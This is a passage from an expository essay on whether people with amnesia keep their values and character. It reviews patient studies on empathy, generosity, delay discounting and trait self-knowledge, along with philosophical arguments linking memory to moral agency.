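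These are mainly changes in confidence and temperament, much as K.C. became less bold after his accident. McCormick's team compared the men with hippocampal damage to seven people with vmPFC damage, using published ratings for the second group. Relatives of the people with vmPFC damage reported much bigger increases in irritability (2.1 points, against 0.2 for the men with hippocampal damage) and in inappropriate emotion (2.3 against 0.8). Impulsiveness and insensitivity are closer to moral character, but the two patient groups did not differ reliably in how much these traits had increased.

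This finding is hard to interpret because groups of five and seven people are too small to show that the two groups are alike. The relatives in the earlier study had also rated the change directly on a five-point scale, and researchers had designed the questionnaire around the effects of vmPFC damage. Similar ratings can have different causes. McCormick and colleagues point out that someone with hippocampal damage may seem to lack initiative because he has forgotten what he meant to do, whereas someone with vmPFC damage may not be motivated to do it. Similarly, a man who doesn't ask about his sister's operation may seem insensitive when he has only forgotten it.

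### Opinions of other people

People also express their values in how they judge others. In *Detestable or marvelous?*, Croft, Duff and colleagues (2010) asked three groups to judge the moral character of strangers. One group had hippocampal damage, another had vmPFC damage, and a comparison group had damage elsewhere in the brain. Participants then read scenarios in which each stranger did something good, bad or neutral, and judged the strangers again. The people with vmPFC damage changed their judgments least. Those with hippocampal damage changed theirs most, and their ratings moved towards very good or very bad.

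The people with hippocampal damage clearly cared about right and wrong, since a single act affected their opinions more than anyone else's. In *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, Rubin, Watson and colleagues (2014) argue that the hippocampus normally combines information from many experiences to give an event its context, and that without this context the patients gave too much weight to what they had just seen. For example, a woman who watches a stranger snap at a waiter might remember her own bad days, or a kind uncle who was rude when he was tired, and wait before judging the stranger. If she remembered nothing like that, she might decide that he was a nasty man.

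A gambling task gave a similar result. Participants choose cards from four decks. Some decks offer large wins but even larger losses over time, and others offer smaller wins and losses that leave the player ahead. People with vmPFC damage come to prefer the losing decks, but those with hippocampal damage developed no preference. Rubin and colleagues suggest that the latter group responded to each outcome as it came, switching decks after a loss.

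Croft's participants were judging strangers. If people with amnesia treated acquaintances in the same way, they might turn against a good friend after one slight, or trust a swindler after one favour. But a patient who has known his wife for thirty years has a lot of general knowledge about her to weigh against one unkind act.

### Sympathy and giving

The most troubling evidence about character in amnesia concerns sympathy. Beadle, Tranel and colleagues (2013) began the study reported in *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* partly because relatives had told them that patients had become worse at understanding other people's feelings, showing compassion and offering help. They compared a woman and two men with hippocampal damage from oxygen deprivation with three healthy people of the same sex and similar age and education. All six filled in questionnaires about their own empathy.

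The patients averaged 14.7 out of 28 on taking another person's point of view, against 22.0 for the healthy people. They averaged 22 against 74 on a scale of emotional responsiveness that runs from −132 to +132. On compassion for people in need, the gap was smaller (20.3 against 23.0) and not statistically significant.

Some of these differences arose because the three healthy people rated themselves as unusually empathic. Their scores for emotional responsiveness were 1.4 to 2.9 standard deviations above published norms, while the patients' scores were less than half a standard deviation below the norms. On compassion, the patients' average was almost the same as the average for a group of healthy older adults (20.8). The case for a deficit is strongest on taking another's point of view, where the patients scored about one standard deviation below those older adults.

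Relatives' ratings were available for two patients, and they differed from the patients' own ratings in opposite directions. The woman gave herself 16 for taking another's point of view, but her relative gave her 7. One man gave himself 19 for compassion, and his relative gave him 25.

Beadle's team then tried to provoke sympathy in the woman and one of the men. They played a recording in which a man chats about his day and then, in anguish, reveals that it is the anniversary of his son's death. Before and after listening, the participants rated how sympathetic and compassionate they felt on a five-point scale. After allowing for the effect of a neutral recording, neither patient's rating rose, while the ratings of the two matched healthy people rose by two points and one point.

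But the recording did affect the patients. Afterward, each rated their sadness one point higher, an increase at least as large as the healthy people reported. The man's cheerfulness rating fell by three points, compared with half a point for each healthy person. The patients seem to have shared the father's grief without reporting more concern for him. If so, they were missing something that ordinarily turns shared sadness into sympathy, plausibly the act of taking the father's point of view. However, a written note about a stranger's illness did not sadden them, and two people's reactions to one recording are limited evidence.

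That note came from a second experiment. The participants read notes, supposedly from people they were about to play against, and then divided ten dollars with each of them in whole dollars. The other player had to accept any offer. One note's writer had been followed by another car while running errands, and the other's had just learned that he or she had a possibly fatal skin cancer.

Seven healthy people gave an average of $4.14 to the writer of the neutral note, who had been running errands, and $5.71 to the writer with cancer. The woman with amnesia gave $4 to each, and the man with amnesia gave $6 to each. On average, the two patients gave $5, about as much as the healthy people gave across the two notes, but the story of the illness did not make them give more.

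Even this conclusion is uncertain, because it rests on only two patients. The healthy people varied considerably in how much more they gave to the person with cancer. If their differences followed a bell curve, about one healthy person in six would have given nothing extra either, and the two patients might have belonged to that minority before their brains were damaged. Many other experiments in this field, such as Rubin's examples of creative thinking, draw on the same small pool of patients from Iowa, including these two, so agreement among several studies may reflect the peculiarities of the same few people.

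Research with healthy people makes Beadle's result more believable. Rubin and colleagues describe work by Gaesser and Schacter, who found that people reported stronger intentions to help after vividly imagining or remembering helping someone. *How Imagination and Memory Shape the Moral Mind* reviews such evidence and argues that a complete account of moral thinking must include episodic memory, though it describes the research as being at an early stage. If vividly imagining or remembering an episode normally makes people more generous, people with amnesia might keep their usual level of giving but not get this increase, which is the pattern Beadle's two patients showed.

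Other kinds of brain damage reduce giving more directly. *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) examines generosity in five people with Urbach-Wiethe disease. According to Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, everyone gave more to people they felt close to, but those with amygdala damage were less generous overall, and their giving fell more steeply as the recipient became more distant. One of them was ungenerous even to people close to her. These five people did not have amnesia, so a change in generosity in someone like H.M., who had also lost both amygdalae, might have nothing to do with memory.

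The vmPFC also affects what people will do for others. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, people chose whether to make an effort to earn a reward for themselves or for someone else. Healthy people and people with brain damage elsewhere were less willing to work for someone else than for themselves. As the effort increased, the value of another person's reward fell about twice as steeply for people with vmPFC damage as for people with damage elsewhere, but the two groups were equally willing to work for themselves. A task like this would suit people with amnesia because it tests what they will do for another person without requiring them to describe their own feelings.

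Amnesia also clearly affects how people talk with one another. Rubin and colleagues report that people with hippocampal damage joked, teased and played with words less than half as often as healthy people when they worked on a task with someone they knew well (187 times in all, against 395). In conversation with a clinician, they also quoted others or themselves less than half as often (185 times against 400). Much everyday teasing and storytelling reworks something from earlier, which is difficult for someone who has forgotten it. Friends may easily mistake this for coldness. Yet people with vmPFC damage, who were less willing to make an effort for others, joked and quoted as much as healthy people.

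## Can someone hold values without remembering a past or picturing a future?

The experiments suggest that people with amnesia still care about right and wrong. Some philosophers and psychologists would reply that caring isn't enough to hold values, because someone who can't remember what he has done or imagine what he might do has no self for those values to belong to, or only a reduced one. The philosopher Carl Craver, who worked with K.C., named this claim the episodic necessity hypothesis. It holds that people need episodic memory to be, have or keep a self.

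Whether the hypothesis is true of values depends on what holding a value requires. Consider a man with dense amnesia who loves his daughter. He values her if he cares what happens to her, and he acts on that value when he gets up to help her with the shopping. He plans his life by it if he saves money for her and remembers why he turned down a job abroad. Amnesia might disrupt the planning without affecting the caring or the acting.

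### Arguments that values need a remembered past

The hypothesis has roots in John Locke, who wrote in the seventeenth century that a person reaches as far back as his consciousness of past actions and thoughts. Schechtman (2024) points out in *Personal identity and mental time travel* that Locke did not say that memory makes someone the same person. Locke's early critic Thomas Reid suggested that consciousness of a past experience could only mean remembering it, and many readers have taken him that way. Locke also called "person" a forensic term, one that people use to assign praise and blame. On a strict reading of Locke, K.C. was not the person who had ridden the motorcycle, but it doesn't follow that he cared about nothing on a given afternoon.

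In a 1750 essay in *The Rambler*, Samuel Johnson argued that memory makes people moral agents, because someone without it could compare only the things in front of him at that moment and would act on impulse.

Endel Tulving extended the argument to the future. In an interview published in 1985, he asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. After 15 seconds of silence, K.C. said he didn't know and described his state of mind as blank. Craver and colleagues also quote him comparing it to being in an empty room and being told to go and find a chair. Tulving thought that K.C. had lost "autonoetic" awareness, the sense that a remembered or imagined experience is one's own. According to *Eliminating episodic memory?*, later studies found that other people with hippocampal damage also had trouble imagining new events.

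Christoph Hoerl linked memory to the idea of the past itself. Applied to values, his argument has five steps:

1. Holding a value involves being able to feel shame, guilt or regret. A woman who never minded having broken a promise would not really value keeping promises.
2. To feel regret about an act, a person has to think of it as past, meaning that it happened once, is over and can't be undone.
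3. A person can think of events as past in this sense only if he can remember particular events as past.
4. People with dense amnesia can't remember particular events.
5. Therefore they can't feel shame, guilt or regret about what they have done, and they do not fully hold values.

Hoerl was concerned with steps 2 and 3, which link memory, the past and these emotions. The conclusion about values also depends on step 1, which someone could reject by saying that caring about a person is already a way of valuing.

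Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett made the most direct case, in *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency* (2010), that moral judgment needs mental time travel, the ability to project oneself into one's past and possible futures. Fileva and Tresan's *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* (2019) illustrates its use with Sally, who is deciding whether her mother was wrong to keep her away from her father after her parents' divorce. Sally knows facts about him, but she also tries to recall what it was like to be his daughter, and her answer will probably depend partly on that.

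Mental time travel in this sense is active, so an involuntary flashback does not count. It is also experiential, and the person must be part of the experience. Knowing that one was once rude to a waiter is not enough, nor is a memory image of the restaurant without oneself in it. Gerrans and Kennett think any good theory of moral judgment must require this ability, so they reject theories that treat a moral judgment as only a gut feeling or as a belief that need not move anyone to act.

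In *Autonoesis and Moral Agency* (2019), Gerrans and Kennett describe a judge with amnesia. She still knows the law and reasons well. If the same case comes before her twice, she weighs the arguments again and reaches the same correct decision, so many people would call her competent. One morning she wakes up in Malaysia and asks where her family is. Someone explains that she decided to get divorced, gave her money to her children and moved abroad. She understands the explanation but has no sense that the decision was hers. Gerrans and Kennett conclude that her moral agency is compromised.

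The example is persuasive about planning, but it does much less to show that the judge has stopped valuing her children. It also combines two losses, because the judge doesn't feel that the decision was hers and didn't know about it until someone told her. A man known as R.B. had only the first problem. He could picture himself studying with friends in a hall of residence, but said it felt as if someone else had described the scene to him. Gerrans and Kennett use his case to show how subtle the feeling of ownership is, but they report no evidence that he judged or behaved any worse without it.

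Fileva and Tresan reply that someone could make moral judgments without being a full moral agent, and that at least some people with impaired mental time travel seem able to make them. They agree that a person needs some awareness of whether her past acts and future options fit her principles, but they doubt that this requires reliving anything. If a woman knows she promised to lend her neighbour a ladder, she can keep the promise, or feel bad about forgetting it, without recalling the conversation.

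### Craver's reply to Locke

Craver's reply to the Lockean argument begins with a repair that Locke's successors made to his theory. Schechtman illustrates the problem they were fixing with the example of a man who sincerely claims to remember leading the Norman army at the Battle of Hastings. Nobody concludes that he is William the Conqueror, because his memory isn't genuine, but it isn't genuine because he isn't William. A theory that defines "the same person" by genuine memory, and genuine memory by "the same person", is therefore circular.

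To avoid this, philosophers replaced memory with quasi-memory. A quasi-memory is an experience like remembering, produced by a physical trace that the original event left. The event need not have happened to the person who has the quasi-memory. If surgeons could copy a memory trace into another person's brain, that person would have a quasi-memory of something that happened to someone else.

Craver argues that this repair takes away the special role of episodic memory. If the right sort of causal chain from past to present is enough, the chain need not end in a recollection. Suppose a teacher once made a girl apologise for mocking a classmate, and the girl grew up unable to enjoy that kind of joke. Even if she has forgotten the afternoon, it left a trace that still affects what she does. Facts, skills and attachments can all come from earlier experience in this way. The philosopher David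 Lewis, whom Schechtman quotes, wanted his beliefs, desires and traits of character to have suitable successors, connected to them by similarity and by cause. K.C. had many such connections to his younger self, though by the same standard his loss of boldness weakens the connection.

Schechtman would not accept that this settles the matter. She thinks a chain of causes and similarities is not enough to explain why people care about their own past and future, and she would say the same of quasi-memory. In her account, people "borrow affect" by remembering and imagining. A woman who vividly recalls how lonely she was in her first week at school feels some of that loneliness again, and it may move her to sit with a new colleague at lunch. Schechtman treats this borrowing as only one part of what makes someone the same person over time, so her theory implies that K.C. had lost something important,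 but not that he had no self.

### What K.C. understood about time

Much of the argument for the hypothesis assumes that people with dense amnesia are stuck in the present. K.C. is a good test because his memory loss was among the most severe on record. Yet he answered sensibly when Craver's colleague Shayna Rosenbaum questioned him about time. He said the future was events that hadn't happened yet, and that he could change it by doing different things but couldn't change the past. He also said that a murderer couldn't later undo the murder.

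He could also put many events from his own life in order. Craver's team gave him 15 events from the two decades before his accident to place on a timeline, and he put ten in the right sequence. He didn't know about four of the other five, which were three accidents in which he had lost consciousness and the time he permed his hair. He placed events too close together and too close to the present, perhaps because he believed he was about ten years younger than he was.

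These answers are strong evidence against step 3 of the argument from Hoerl. K.C. could not remember any event as past, but he knew what it meant for an event to be past and that nothing could undo it. A defender of Hoerl might say that K.C. needed episodic memory to acquire this understanding as a child and then kept it, or that K.C. had learned only how people talk about time. Craver and colleagues raise the second possibility, noting that people blind from birth use visual metaphors competently.

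To find out whether time mattered to K.C., the team gave him the Zimbardo Time Perspective Inventory, a questionnaire about attitudes to past, present and future. He scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure and only slightly higher for fatalism about the present, the belief that nothing he did made any difference, though someone with no sense of the future might be expected to score high on both. His highest scores were for a positive view of his past and for orientation to the future. Three other people with amnesia also scored low on pleasure-seeking and fatalism, or lower than healthy people of their age. One of them was H.C., whose amnesia began in infancy, so a concern for the future can apparently develop even in someone with amnesia from that age.

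The evidence about regret is weaker. K.C. could explain that regret is wishing one hadn't done something, and that a person who feels it might try to make amends. But he couldn't think of anything he regretted or his mother might regret, and he didn't think Richard Nixon had any regrets either. He understood the emotion, but his answers don't show that he felt it. Other people with amnesia may provide better evidence. In an abstract for a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, Craver cites signs of pride, shame and regret in people with episodic amnesia as a reason to doubt that these emotions depend on episodic memory. H.M.'s repeated apologies for bad manners he couldn't remember also look like embarrassment about the past.

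Craver, Cova and colleagues, in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, tested for regret indirectly, with gambles. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. But most also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, even though this is the same choice with both chances divided by four. One explanation is that people foresee how much they would regret giving up a certain gain and ending up with nothing. If foreseeing that regret required picturing the moment, K.C. should not have shown the usual inconsistency, but he showed it as much as healthy people did. He may have been sensitive to regret without picturing it. Or regret may not explain the inconsistency in anyone, in which case the result is weak evidence about K.C.'s feelings.

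### Waiting for money

People often prefer a smaller sum now to a larger sum later. Psychologists call this delay discounting, because the delay reduces what the later sum is worth to the person. Suppose someone finds $50 today and $100 in a year equally good, so the delayed $100 is worth $50 to her today. A common formula for such choices is V = A ÷ (1 + kD), where V is what the delayed amount is worth today, A is that amount, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. With D in months, her k is 1/12, because 100 ÷ (1 + 12/12) = 50. The table compares her with two imaginary people, one who strongly prefers money now (k = 1) and one who doesn't discount at all (k = 0).

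| | $100 in 3 months | $100 in 1 year | $100 in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting | $80 | $50 | $25 |
| Living for the present | $25 | $8 | $3 |
| Ignoring time | $100 | $100 | $100 |

K.C.'s choices should have looked like the second row if he were trapped in the present, and like the third if time meant nothing to him. Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, tested him and five other people with amnesia against 20 healthy people. They chose between an immediate sum and a later $100 or $2,000, at seven delays ranging from a week to ten years. At each delay, a computer first offered half the later amount immediately, then raised or lowered the offer in smaller and smaller steps until it approximated the immediate sum that the person valued as much as the later one.

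All six patients discounted delayed rewards normally. K.C. was at the 50th percentile for willingness to wait for $100 and the 63rd for $2,000. The patients also responded normally to risk when choosing between a certain sum and a larger, uncertain one. These results are fairly good evidence against Johnson's argument, because K.C. could compare something on offer now with something ten years away and give the delay a reasonable weight.

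He did it without picturing what he would do with the money. When Kwan pressed him, he said he supposed he would put it in the bank, and he attributed his choices to a gut feeling. D.A. estimated inflation and interest rates, drawing on the profession he had before his illness. None of the six reported imagining how they would spend the money. They may have relied on general knowledge, for example that a month is short and a hundred dollars is worth having.

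K.C.'s money was imaginary, though. In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced* (Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues, 2023), seven people with amnesia sat through real delays of up to 25 seconds to see a whole photograph instead of one partly hidden behind thick black lines. They kept choosing the delayed reward, which is the opposite mistake to living for the present. Waiting a few seconds for a picture is very different from keeping a promise, but the result suggests that someone with hippocampal damage may be bad at judging from experience when waiting has stopped being worthwhile.

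### Being moved by an imagined future

In *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency* (2017), Gerrans and Kennett argue that people make decisions partly by sampling how alternative futures would feel, and that people who can't "feel the future" are compromised as agents to varying degrees. K.C.'s normal discounting does not refute this version of their view. A test of it has to examine how imagining a future event affects a choice.

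Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *The medial temporal lobes are critical for reward-based decision making*, ran such a test. In ordinary choices about money, patients with amnesia discounted delayed sums much as healthy people did. The researchers then asked everyone to imagine a specific event before choosing, such as spending $42 at a theatre in two months' time. This made healthy people more willing to wait for the money but did not change the patients' choices.

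The patients had tried to do as the researchers asked. In a letter about the experiment, *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus* (2015), Palombo and colleagues say that the patients mostly described specific events, but with very little detail. Among the healthy people, those who described more sensory details also changed their choices more. This fits the idea that picturing a future event vividly makes it count for more now, and that people with amnesia can't picture it vividly enough.

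Kwan got a different result with the six people she had tested before. She used events from their own lives, such as a granddaughter's birthday party in a month, and let them consult calendars to find some. Most of the six became more willing to wait, by amounts within the range of healthy people. They may not have needed to picture the events. Knowing that he loves his granddaughter and that she will be at the party gives a man much more reason to value next month than "Imagine spending $42 at a theatre" does.

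K.C. gained the least, with a change at the 5th percentile, which Kwan classed as borderline impaired. D.A.'s change was at the 18th. These two had the most extensive damage in and around the hippocampus. B.L. and D.G., who gained the most, had lost oxygen, which can leave more of the hippocampus and surrounding tissue intact. Kwan warns that healthy people also varied a lot, and that a few became less willing to wait after imagining the event. Even so, the two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because a familiar future event can affect the choices of someone with moderate amnesia but may hardly affect those of someone who has lost as much as K.C. had.

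Gerrans and Kennett are probably right that people with dense amnesia lack something that helps others plan. Many people know they ought to visit an ageing parent, but imagining the parent alone may be what gets them to buy a ticket. Someone who can't imagine the scene has to rely on general knowledge of what they ought to do, and may act on it less often. This weakens the value's effect on distant choices, but the person may care about the parent as much as ever.

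### Valuing without a view of one's whole life

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska reached a similar conclusion about Alzheimer's disease, which usually damages the hippocampus early. She was replying to Ronald Dworkin, who argued that carers should follow the wishes people expressed before they developed dementia. Dworkin distinguished the pleasures of the moment from "critical interests", a person's convictions about what makes her life good. He thought people with dementia could no longer form critical interests because doing so requires a grasp of one's life as a whole. On his view, someone with dementia can still enjoy an ice cream but no longer has values of her own for carers to respect.

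Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes this. She argues that valuing something is more than wanting it, but doesn't require a view of one's whole life. People who value something tie their self-respect to it and think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. For example, a woman with Alzheimer's disease might help new arrivals at her day centre find their coats. She might be ashamed when she snaps at one of them, and think less of herself if she stopped wanting to help. Even if she couldn't say how this fits into her life story, or what she did last week, she would still value helping people. According to The Justice's *Who decides now?* (2025), Jaworska also holds that people with dementia can form new values as well as keep old ones.

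Jaworska opens her paper with a remark by the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria that a man "does not consist of memory alone". Luria wrote this to Oliver Sacks about J.G., the sailor whom Sacks saw absorbed in the Mass.

Jaworska's argument about having values is convincing, because healthy people don't often meet Dworkin's standard either. Few people consult a view of their whole life before they comfort a crying child. But her claim applies only while a person can still care about something steadily, and Alzheimer's disease eventually damages much more than the hippocampus. The disease also makes choices about the future harder. *Subjective Time in Dementia*, a review, reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems discount delayed rewards more steeply the worse they are at remembering events and imagining the future. K.C. discounted normally despite a much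 deeper loss of episodic memory, so the steeper discounting in Alzheimer's disease may come from other damage.

Someone with dementia can therefore hold a value and still choose against it. A grandfather might badly want a new truck and not realise that buying it would use up the money his grandchildren depend on, even though he still cares about them. If his daughter explains the problem, he may drop the idea at once, but she may have to explain it again the next day. The judge in Malaysia would need the same sort of help. A letter in her own handwriting explaining why she left would let her check whether she still agreed with the reasons, though it would not bring back the feeling of having decided. Many people with ordinary memories also rely on whether they still agree with the reasons when they stand by a choice they made 20 years ago and can no longer remember making.

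## How can traits and attitudes form without memory of the events behind them?

Someone who stands by a choice she can't remember making must be relying on some lasting effect of earlier experience. This effect is hard to identify in healthy people, because they usually remember some of the experience as well, but it is easier to see in people with dense amnesia. Psychologists have found that these patients can acquire fears, preferences and a fairly accurate idea of their own personality without recalling the events responsible.

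### Fears and preferences with forgotten causes

In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described shaking hands with a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome while hiding a pin between his fingers. According to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, she was later reluctant to shake his hand but did not specifically recall the pinprick. When he pressed her for a reason, she said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands, treating what she had learned from the event as common knowledge.

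The case of the woman and the pin is a single anecdote, but a controlled experiment points the same way. Researchers repeatedly showed people a signal followed by a startling noise, and measured how much they sweated when the signal appeared. A patient with damage to both hippocampi began to sweat at the signal but could not report which signals came with the noise. A patient with damage to both amygdalae could report this but did not begin to sweat at the signal. A third patient, with both kinds of damage, did neither. The bodily reaction therefore seems to depend on the amygdala, and it can develop in someone who learns nothing he can put into words.

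The German psychiatrist Gustav Störring reported a more dramatic reaction in Mr. B, a young man who lost his memory after gas poisoning in 1926 and once fled a hospital room. Later doctors disputed how much of Mr. B's amnesia came from brain damage, so his case is weak evidence.

A man known as Boswell provides better evidence, and it concerns something closer to affection. Herpes encephalitis had destroyed much of both his temporal lobes, including the hippocampus and the amygdala. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, Tranel, Damasio and colleagues call his loss of the ability to learn facts one of the most severe ever reported. Yet he seemed to go to some members of staff more readily than to others. To find out whether he was learning who was kind, the researchers had three people treat him differently over five days. One was warm and gave him whatever he asked for, one was neutral,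 and one was brusque, refused his requests and set him tedious tests.

Afterwards Boswell could say nothing about any of the three. The researchers then showed him sets of four photographs, each containing one of these people among strangers, and asked whom he would go to for help and who was his friend. Antonio Damasio reports in *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999) that Boswell picked the kind person more than 80% of the time, the neutral one about as often as expected by chance, and the unfriendly one almost never. Because only one person played each role, Boswell might just have preferred some faces to others. But the unfriendly one was an attractive young woman, so her looks should have counted in her favour.

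Tranel and Damasio (1993) concluded in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence* that such learning requires neither the hippocampus nor the amygdala. They also pointed out that only a patient like Boswell could show it so clearly, because anyone with better factual memory could answer by remembering what had happened.

Their conclusion about the amygdala conflicts with the experiment on the startling noise and with Todorov and Olson's *Robust learning of affective trait associations with faces*. Todorov and Olson showed people faces, each with a description of something good or bad the person had done, and later asked how trustworthy and likeable each face looked. A patient with hippocampal damage preferred the faces that had come with good deeds, much as healthy people did. Two patients whose damage extended into the left amygdala and the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe,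 showed little sign of learning.

The difference may lie in what the patients experienced. Todorov and Olson's participants read about strangers' behaviour, whereas people were kind or rude to Boswell himself for five days. The brain may have more than one way to learn whom to trust, and repeated treatment in person may work where a written sentence fails. But with one patient on one side and two on the other, this is a guess. The evidence that such learning does not require the hippocampus is firmer, since Boswell and the hippocampal patient both learned whom to like without a working one.

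### Moods and choices

Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, studied moods rather than attitudes to particular people. They showed film clips to five people with damage to both hippocampi and to five healthy people. The clips were sad on one day, such as the funeral in *Steel Magnolias*, and funny on another (Scientific American, *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*). Participants rated their feelings before the clips, straight afterwards, after a memory test five to ten minutes later, and 20 to 30 minutes after the films.

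The healthy people remembered about six to eight times as many details as the patients, but all five patients still felt the emotion from the clips after the memory test. According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, one woman cried for several minutes at the sad clips and stayed sad for well over half an hour, even though she couldn't recall any details of them.

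The patients' sadness even lasted longer than the healthy people's. Feinstein suggested that the patients had trouble getting over a sadness they could not explain. One of them said that when she felt really sad she had to find out why, but that she just accepted good feelings. Merel Kindt, a psychologist who studies fear memories, was disappointed that the researchers had not tested Feinstein's idea by telling the patients why they were sad. If he is right, telling them should shorten the sadness.

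Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues found much the same in Alzheimer's disease. In their experiment, as Discover describes it, four patients could not remember any details of the sad films. All four still felt sad after the memory test, and three still did half an hour later.

A mood that lasts half an hour is not a trait, and H.M.'s unease on the drive to Boston had also gone by the next day. But the two experiments together suggest how a patient's surroundings might shape him. A cheerful nurse leaves him in a good mood one morning, and after many such mornings he may, like Boswell, come to prefer her company. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy for people with profound amnesia, argues that this ability to learn the emotional value of experiences is crucial to forming and keeping relationships.

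People's own choices may also change what they like. In a standard experiment, people rate several things, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate everything again. They tend to rate the thing they chose higher than before and the rejected one lower. A common explanation is that people are uncomfortable about having turned down something good, so they persuade themselves that they chose well. *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* reports that amnesic patients changed their ratings as much as healthy people did, which suggests that the effect doesn't require remembering the choice.

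If this result holds, people's actions could still shape their character even when they can't remember what they did. But *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* reports that preferences changed only for things people correctly remembered choosing or rejecting.

A weakness in the method may help explain the conflict. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that ratings are imprecise. Suppose a woman slightly prefers a blue print to a green one but happens to give them the same rating. She will probably choose the blue print, and her second rating is likely to show the preference she had all along. The choice seems to have moved her ratings apart, although it changed nothing. A patient with amnesia would show the same pattern for the same reason. The evidence that forgotten choices shape preferences is therefore much weaker than the evidence that forgotten treatment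 does.

### Knowing what one is like

Boswell learned about other people, whereas K.C. learned about himself. K.C.'s description of his own personality, which Tulving reported in 1993, matched the man he became after the accident, although he could not recall any occasion when he had been quiet or bold.

The psychologist Stanley Klein found that other people who had lost their memories could describe themselves accurately. One was W.J., an 18-year-old student who hit her head in a fall and temporarily forgot everything from the previous six or seven months, including her first term at university. She rated what she had been like that term, once during the amnesia and again after her memories returned. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for healthy students who rated themselves twice.

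D.B., who remembered nothing he had ever done, was also consistent in rating his own personality. His ratings on two occasions correlated at 0.69, and they correlated at 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him, about what Klein's team found in healthy families. Klein (2012), in *The sense of diachronic personal identity*, points out that D.B. had lost much other knowledge. He knew where he was born but not in which year, could not name any childhood friend, and thought that the British had discovered America in 1812. He also could not describe his daughter's personality accurately, although he lived with her.

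Klein proposes that the mind summarizes traits from many occasions and keeps the summaries, such as "usually stubborn", in a store of their own. A person can then answer a question about herself without recalling the occasions. He thinks D.B.'s case suggests that this store is separate even from the rest of semantic memory.

Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus tested whether healthy people judge their own traits by recalling particular events. They timed people as they recalled an occasion when they had shown a trait, such as stubbornness. If people decide whether they are stubborn by searching their memories for stubborn behaviour, making that judgement first should speed up the recall. It sped up recall no more than defining the word did. Judging a trait did speed up recall when people were judging people or situations they had little experience of. People apparently rely on particular occasions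 until they have seen enough of them to form a summary.

Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution and Episodic Memory*, argue that episodes remain useful alongside summaries because they allow people to reconsider someone's past behaviour when they learn something new. Suppose a man has visited his elderly neighbour every week for years, and her family thinks of him as kind. Then they discover that he has been persuading her to change her will. A relative who remembers the visits can go back over them and notice how often he asked about the house. A relative with amnesia has only the summary "kind" and the new fact, and may give too much weight to one or the other. Rubin and colleagues proposed something similar about the patients who judged strangers so extremely after a single act.

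W.J. and D.B. show that trait summaries can survive the loss of episodes, but they don't show that new summaries can form without them. W.J.'s memory still worked throughout the term she described, and D.B. had nearly eighty years to learn what he was like before he lost his. K.C. is more informative because his personality changed when he became amnesic, so he had to learn about the new one afterwards. He could learn some new facts if he met them often enough, and he may have learned what he was now like slowly, from his own behaviour or from what his family said about him.

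Alternatively, K.C. may not have stored knowledge of his personality at all. Someone asked whether he is shy can imagine walking into a party and notice how he feels about it. The title of *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* states this theory. On this account, K.C. described his current personality because he was consulting his current feelings. His trouble picturing scenes makes this less likely, though he may not need to picture a party in detail to have a feeling about it.

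### Self-descriptions that are out of date

A patient can also give a stable, detailed description of a personality they no longer have. Klein's example is K.R., the woman with Alzheimer's disease whose description of herself matched her personality before the illness. He wrote in 2012 that he and his colleagues had yet to find a patient, even one with Alzheimer's disease, who could not report their traits reliably and accurately. K.R.'s report, however, was accurate only about her past personality. It is evidence that she relied on stored summaries of her traits, because if she had consulted her current feelings, she should have described something closer to her current personality. It also shows that these summaries can stop being updated.

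Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, looked for the same problem in 12 people with the frontal variant of frontotemporal dementia, now called bvFTD. They also tested 10 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older people. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about their own personality. A close relative filled it in twice, describing the participant as they were now and as they had been before the illness (or, for healthy participants, before retirement or five years earlier).

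The table compares the patients' self-ratings with those two descriptions. On this scale, ten points is one standard deviation in the general population. A minus sign means patients rated themselves lower than their relatives did.

| Trait | bvFTD: gap from current self | bvFTD: gap from former self | Alzheimer's: gap from current self | Alzheimer's: gap from former self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-hearted | −15.5 | −4.8 | 0.3 | −5.7 |
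| Aloof | −20.7 | 1.3 | −3.1 | 3.6 |
| Submissive | −15.4 | 1.2 | −12.3 | 0.5 |
| Warm | 12.3 | 4.9 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Outgoing | 18.8 | −2.6 | 8.8 | 0.7 |

The people with bvFTD were badly wrong about their current personalities but close to their relatives' memories of what they used to be like. Rankin and colleagues report that patients' self-ratings were closer to their former selves on six of the questionnaire's eight traits, and not clearly closer to either description on the other two. One of the six, assurance, was nearly a tie, since patients rated themselves about nine points above their relatives' current description and seven below the former one.

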